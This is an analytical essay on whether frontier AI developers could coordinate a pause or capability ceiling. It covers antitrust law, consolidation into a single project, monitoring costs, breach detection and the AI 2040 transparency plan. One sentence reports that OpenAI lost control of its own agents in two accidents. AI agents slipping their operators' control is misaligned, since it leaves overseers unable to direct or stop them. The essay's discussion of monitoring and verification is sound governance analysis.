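The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how long a company thinks it can wait alone. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is 90 days ahead, a 14-day wait could use up about 16% of that lead, a six-week delay about 47%, and a 90-day wait all of it. These are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. The leader would lose much less if every rival waited too.

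Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short and wants development to stop. As an optimistic case, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous capability levels. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add at most 84 days. With the legal waiting period, the total would be 360 to 540 days, which reaches the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

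Other leaders called for different measures on the same day. Altman and Brockman wanted limits on how far AI may exceed people, and common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Around the same time, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article that collects these statements, notes that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Only four companies had made statements, and they were still far from making the identical proposals that a quota requires in Selten's model.

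### How far agreement went

The table orders the year's requests by how much each would restrict a company. It leaves out statements of general support.

| What was asked | Who accepted | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Help to develop tools for pacing | 1,171 employees, as individuals | Nothing |
| Internal controls and an outside auditor | Six companies | A public promise without penalties |
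| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI | Public promises and the terms agreed with evaluators |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic, for 14 days | Its own decision |
| A joint limit on speed or capability | Nobody | Nothing |

Fewer companies agreed as the demands increased, from six to two, then one, then none. Even two is an overcount. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would achieve much, since a company could follow the letter of the rule and ignore its purpose.

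Participation thinned partly because of who was asked. Nobody pressed a Chinese developer to accept evaluators, and the accord was an American document from the start. The two companies that accepted the most also had the strongest models for much of the autumn, which gave them more room to slow down. OpenAI also had more reason to slow down, because it had just had two serious accidents in which it lost control of its own agents.

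### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons behind them.

Holland & Knight's lawyers and Felstead both warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. Good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good, and an industry cannot exempt itself by claiming otherwise. Felstead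 acknowledges that courts might be more lenient about AI, where the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that chance against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead reviews the versions of a pause in *Coordinated Pausing* and finds little risk if each developer decides for itself, because there is no agreement. A signed pausing agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall between the two, because one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause enforceable are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

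Holland & Knight's lawyers say that existing safe harbours give only partial protection. The main one, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Members that notify the government before they are sued risk paying only actual damages instead of triple damages. Developers could therefore pool alignment research fairly safely. But the Act does not generally protect an agreement that restricts members' other research, as a hold would. It also covers organisations that write technical standards, but not the companies that take part in them.

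The number of participants hardly matters to the basic prohibition, since two competitors are enough for an illegal agreement. It can matter under the rule of reason, because an agreement that covers more of the market does more harm to competition. Until December 2024, when the federal antitrust agencies withdrew them, guidelines on collaborations between competitors made a challenge to joint research less likely if at least three independent research efforts of comparable strength remained outside it. A hold has to include every strong developer, because any left outside can exceed the ceiling. An effective hold is therefore likely to look worse to an antitrust lawyer than one that leaves some strong developers out.

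The number of developers also matters indirectly. The law punishes agreement, but companies that each slow down on their own, even while watching one another, generally break no law. If developers behave like the sellers in the laboratory markets, two leaders might legally slow down together without discussing it, while a larger group would need the kind of discussion that lawyers advise against.

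Government approval does not necessarily protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. Oil companies told the Supreme Court in 1940 that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices, but the Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. A presidential signature on a voluntary accord would probably not protect AI developers either. A promise by federal agencies not to sue would help, but private plaintiffs and the states could still sue.

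Felstead writes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, since the courts protect joint petitions to the government. The Defense Production Act might offer an intermediate route. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies, but nobody has tested whether it could cover an agreement to develop something more slowly.

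Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, don't think antitrust law is a real obstacle. They call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government acts. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but he wants a narrow one with conditions that keep it from becoming cover for ordinary collusion.

### Would a few people be enough?

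One argument against pessimism about the number of developers is that very few people would have to agree to a pause. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all said that AI could be catastrophic, and between them they have enormous wealth, skill and influence. If the four decided to pause together, they could surely find engineers to work out the verification, and would then have one more person to persuade, China's leader.

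The events of September partly support this. All four leaders publicly backed slowing down soon after Amodei's essay, so the number of companies did not stop them from endorsing the same goal. But eleven weeks later they had not agreed on any terms. They could not lawfully have signed a pause on their own in any case, and Trump, whose support they needed for an exemption, opposed it.

The leaders may also have less freedom than their positions suggest. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis run companies that depend on investors or a parent company, and their influence might not survive a long halt. Anthropic went public in mid-November, and its shares rose by more than 10% on the day it announced its delay. Investors did not obviously punish the company, though the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before. Musk owns more of his business but still needs capital from people who expect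 growth. Staff might resist a halt less than outsiders assume. Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

Leaders who fear a disaster may still prefer to race. Suppose two companies could either share the future equally or race, which would give each a 49% chance of controlling all of it and carry a 2% chance of disaster. A leader who values half the future at exactly half the whole would share it, since 50% is more than 49%, but one who values half at 48% of the whole would race. A leader might also race, even at considerable risk, because they expect a careless rival to build a dangerous system.

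Some developers may not want a pause at all. Thezvi asks Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and two of his reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would apply even if everyone joined. Having fewer developers would not make a halt attractive to a leader who holds that view, but it might make pacing easier, which Amodei says he wants.

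### The charge of protecting incumbents

Many critics think the leading companies want rules because rules would protect them. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (Il Foglio, 2026) calls Amodei's plan a sort of cartel of the largest American companies. Anthropic accepts a costly constraint and asks the state to impose it on everyone else, which economists call raising rivals' costs. The article also cites Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Preachers supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons and illegal sellers supported them for profit, and on this view Anthropic has both motives.

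David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November plan obvious regulatory capture. Large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that companies with small custom models could not. Amodei answers that the law would apply only to frontier companies. That would be enough for a short hold, but in a long one, smaller organisations could reach the ceiling as training got cheaper, and the law would fail unless it covered them too.

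The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds concerns about the evaluators. It reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, and that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he wrote. Karpf sees this as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself.

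Amodei's other positions fit the charge less well. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulation. A company mainly seeking protection would probably take the opposite position on both. Anthropic has also delayed its own training run while rivals release new models, although a six-week delay is a modest sacrifice.

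Whether a hold can be enforced depends more on which developers join it than on the motive behind it. Rules that protect members' profits give them a reason to comply, as the market for CFC substitutes did for DuPont. But incumbents who benefit from keeping others out have little reason to admit them on equal terms, and a hold that excludes a capable developer fails once that developer reaches the ceiling.

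### What the year says about numbers

The record is one case with many causes, and it contains no small agreement that succeeded where a large one failed. The six signatories of the accord did not agree on a joint limit, and neither did Anthropic and OpenAI as a pair. Antitrust law, Trump's opposition, the lack of an agreed measure of capability and a leader's belief that stopping is undesirable would have hindered an agreement between two companies as well as one among six.

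The number of developers did not prevent agreement on modest terms. Six companies signed the accord seventeen days after Amodei's essay, and more than a thousand employees signed a one-sentence statement. But when slowing down required a real sacrifice from a company, coordination was already difficult with only two or three rivals. Anthropic's June offer depended on other developers near the frontier slowing down verifiably. OpenAI stopped some of its work in September, but Google did not join it, and OpenAI was releasing models again by late November. Each company's restraint was so brief that its rivals hardly had to change what they were doing.

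Legislation could make it possible to distinguish some of these causes. If Congress permitted joint limits, and Anthropic and OpenAI then agreed on one while the wider group could not, that would be evidence that the number of developers matters. If the two still failed to agree, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps how each values the lead or judges the danger.

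## Would merging developers make a hold easier to enforce?

If several companies cannot agree to slow down together, one option is consolidation, which means merging them into fewer decision-making bodies. In its most ambitious form, a single project would do all the frontier training for a country or the world. A merged company could cap its own training without the kind of agreement between competitors that antitrust law may forbid, but the same law would probably obstruct the merger.

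### The case for a single project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose an international body that would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. The consortium would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make versions it could prove safe. It would build stronger models only if it succeeded. This amounts to a capability hold whose limit can rise.

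Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing finished models is not enough, because a system can become dangerous while it is still in training. Someone therefore has to watch each training run and be able to stop it, which is simpler with one place to watch and one management to persuade. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping a hold, merging five developers into two raises the chance that all of them keep it from 77% to 90%, and merging them into one raises it to 95%.

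One facility may also be easier to guard than several. The consortium would keep its computers off the internet, divide its scientists into groups that know only their own part of the work, and check their backgrounds. Security matters for a hold because anyone who steals the best model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can start at the hold's capability limit instead of months behind it.

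Merging also removes the competitive pressure against safer designs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these designs to be less capable and less attractive to customers, a disadvantage sometimes called the safety tax. A company that adopts them may lose business to one that doesn't, but a project with no competitors doesn't face that risk.

The remaining argument for merging appears in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an analysis by the research group Forethought that ends up doubting the idea. It explains that pooling the West's computing power could lengthen America's lead over China, which would let America pause for longer without falling behind. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead of the nearest outsider, which advances 14 points a year on Epoch's index, and a merger raises the leaders' own pace from 14 points to 18. After a year, their lead has grown to a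 little over seven months. But all the extra time comes from the leaders reaching each level earlier, because the outsider gets there on the same date as before. Safety researchers would have longer to study strong models, but the world would face those models sooner.

These benefits all depend on stopping everyone else from developing frontier AI. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, says a global cap on computing power would keep the consortium out of a race. Enforcing that cap resembles enforcing a hold among separate developers. Cloud companies would have to refuse large training runs, member states would have to check one another, and governments would have to track AI chips and withhold them from non-members.

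The number of organisations to watch would also grow. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power, that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train the best models of 2023. Their paper suggested banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and lowering the limit as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a run of about 4 × 10²² operations would reach the same capability by 2026. The consortium's research could make this worse if it found ways to get the same capability from smaller models and those methods leaked, because outsiders could use them to make large models stronger.

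### How a merger could weaken a hold

If five equal developers merged into two, each would have 2.5 times as much computing power as each of the original five. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, that increase is equivalent to about ten months of algorithmic progress, so a merger without a ceiling could speed up frontier progress. Forethought thinks bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might offset this, but cannot tell which effect would be larger.

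A ceiling that takes effect before the merger solves the immediate problem, because the merged companies would not be allowed to use their chips to pass it. But they would still have the chips if the hold collapsed. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that Tom Davidson made a similar criticism of another plan. He called computing power that the rules keep out of capability research "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down.

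Rivals outside the merger may react too. Forethought suggests that China might merge its own projects, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A rival would have some reason to feel threatened, since *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for a national project tied to counterintelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. If an outsider four months behind raised its pace by half, it would catch up with a halted leader in less than three months. Forethought says China may lack the chips to speed up much, in which case a merger would lengthen America's lead and reduce the pressure to race, but its best guess is that the race would intensify.

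Competitors can also catch one another cheating. Forethought points out that a single project leaves fewer outsiders with both the expertise to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of secretly breaking the hold in a given year, and each rival independently has a 30% chance of noticing. Merging five developers into two would lower the chance of a breach that year from 23% to 10%. But the chance of an unnoticed breach would rise slightly, from about 6% to 7%, because each developer would have one rival watching it instead of four.

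The strength of this objection depends on how well rivals can detect a breach. Companies in 2026 could not inspect one another's training runs, and a company that exposed a competitor might bring stricter rules on itself. If each rival had only a 5% chance of noticing, merging would cut the chance of an unnoticed breach from about 19% to 9%. A capable inspector would make the rivals' help less important in either case.

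A merged project might also be harder to stop once it was powerful. Forethought expects it to work closely with its government, which would then depend on the organisation it was supposed to police. Lawmakers could impose checks, such as limits on lobbying, but a powerful project might ignore them or get them repealed, whereas competition between developers is harder to remove. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising Western development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power, though it considers the question very uncertain. Closeness to government could make a hold easier to enforce, since a government that controls the project can order it to stop, but this doesn't help if the government itself wants to continue.

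A merger would also not end the need for checking, though much of it would move inside the organisation. Forethought notes that teams within one project may still race each other. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and still identifies four priorities and seven safety features for reducing the risks. Inspection inside a merged company would be easier in one respect, because teams that share an employer have less reason to hide trade secrets from one another.

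Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. The project kept the bomb secret from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside it passed details to the Soviet Union. Some security risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so a large enough merged project could be harder to protect than the separate companies.

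Forethought also mentions centralising the decision without merging the companies. Separate companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model, much as Amodei proposed in November. They could still watch one another, and none would gain the others' chips.

### Five developers become two

Suppose five developers are keeping a hold and a sixth, four months behind, has not joined. The five then merge into two equal companies. The table compares the hold before and after the mergers, using the invented monitoring budget from the earlier example and a 1% chance each month of wrongly accusing each member.

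| | Five separate developers | Two merged companies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly monitoring budget | $135 million | $123 million |
| Chance of a false alarm in a year, members only | 45% | 21% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a year, including the outsider | 64% | 48% |
| Confidence needed in each other member, ignoring the outsider | 84% | 50% |
| Confidence needed in each other member, if the outsider has a 60% chance of stopping at the ceiling | 96% | 83% |
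| Time until the outsider can reach the ceiling | 4 months | 4 months |

Monitoring costs fall the least. Two companies need fewer resident inspection teams, which saves $12 million, but they still own the same fifteen data centres. The search for undeclared training, which includes keeping track of the outsider, costs as much as before. The $12 million saving disappears if a company 2.5 times as large needs a team 2.5 times as large.

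Merging developers makes verification easier if the chance of a mistake depends on how many companies inspectors check. If it depends on the number of training runs or data centres, the risk stays at 45%. The outsider is harder to judge than any member because inspectors cannot visit it. The third row assumes that the outsider comes within reach of the ceiling after four months, and that members then have a 5% chance each month of wrongly concluding that it has gone past.

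Of the obstacles to enforcing a hold, merging most reduces the need for trust between members. In the laboratory game where the lowest choice sets everyone's payoff, cooperating is worthwhile only if all the others are more likely than not to cooperate. Going from five members to two therefore lowers the confidence needed in each other member from 84% to 50%. But merging itself requires some trust up front, since each company has to hand its secrets to its merger partners.

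The outsider limits how much merging helps. If it has a 60% chance of stopping at the ceiling, each merged company must be 83% sure that the other will stop, almost as sure as each of the five had to be about each rival when nobody was outside. If the outsider's chance of stopping is below 50%, the hold isn't worthwhile under this rule however much the members trust each other, whether there are five of them or two.

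Merging doesn't lengthen the hold either, because the outsider's lag stays the same. If each developer has a 95% chance of complying for a full year, the chance that all of them comply for the four months before the outsider catches up is about 92% with five developers and 97% with two. That gain is small, and the merger itself could easily take more than four months.

Persuading the sixth developer to join could achieve much more than a merger. If the next outsider were a year behind, a hold among all six would have a 74% chance of lasting the full year. If the first breach ended the hold, it would last about ten months on average, compared with about four for the merged pair. A merger might help indirectly if two large companies could bargain with the sixth developer more easily than five could.

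### Many companies in a few places

The monitoring budget in this example barely falls because the merged companies keep all their data centres. A plan published in July 2026 would instead keep the companies separate and bring their data centres together. The plan, *AI 2040*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

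The plan does not depend on a fixed number of developers. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models under a ceiling that both countries raised together. Other companies and countries would be free to catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team produced the scenario, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, so a growing number of developers is a goal of his plan.

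*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how the checking would work. Companies would train models and run experiments on campuses that each contained several companies' data centres. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, would ensure that every company's activity was logged. Anyone could read the code and experimental results. Model weights would stay inside, partly because a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data would make them very slow to steal. Each government would regulate its own companies and could verify what the other's were doing.

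With this design, a new company needs another log but not necessarily another inspection site. In the invented budget, moving the five developers' fifteen data centres onto three campuses would save $12 million a year, the same amount as merging the companies into two. That figure leaves out the much larger cost of moving and optimistically assumes that a campus costs no more to inspect than a single data centre. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

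Openness would also reduce the incentive to cheat, because a company that had to publish its new algorithms would gain little by rushing to find them. A company planning a forbidden training run might outwit a small team of overworked auditors, but it could not predict what thousands of outsiders would look for in the logs. Rival companies would have the evidence and the motive to report one another, a check that merging them would remove.

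The plan accepts that openness helps secret projects. It roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, 47% if researchers and auditors worked behind a security boundary and released edited reports, and 14% if nobody inside could leave or send information out. The last option is close to the secrecy that Hausenloy and colleagues want, but everyone outside would have to take the auditors' word that the rules were being kept. The plan favors openness because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects.

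Even with only two parties, a breach of a hold could go undetected. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could use it to run superintelligent AI without the other finding out.

Plan A deals with outsiders by controlling chips. Alexander reports the team's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate, that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power by the start of the deal. The team is substantially uncertain about these figures. The figures also apply to a hidden project with few chips, which is a much weaker threat than the sixth developer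 in the example. A company with large data centres of its own, only four months behind, would have to come under the chip controls first. Until then, publishing the members' algorithms would help it catch up.

Even if governments could see what every company does, they would still have to decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for making those decisions. The plan could therefore succeed at monitoring but fail at verification, for example if two governments read the same log and disagreed about whether a training run broke the rules. One of the scenario's writers replied that handling such disputes case by case, with the research in the open, would still be a significant improvement on the present.

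Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Leading companies would have to give up their most valuable secrets, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. A METR employee argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that a narrower system based on third-party auditing is more likely. That system would again need a separate inspection team for each company, but having several companies share a campus could still reduce the number of sites.
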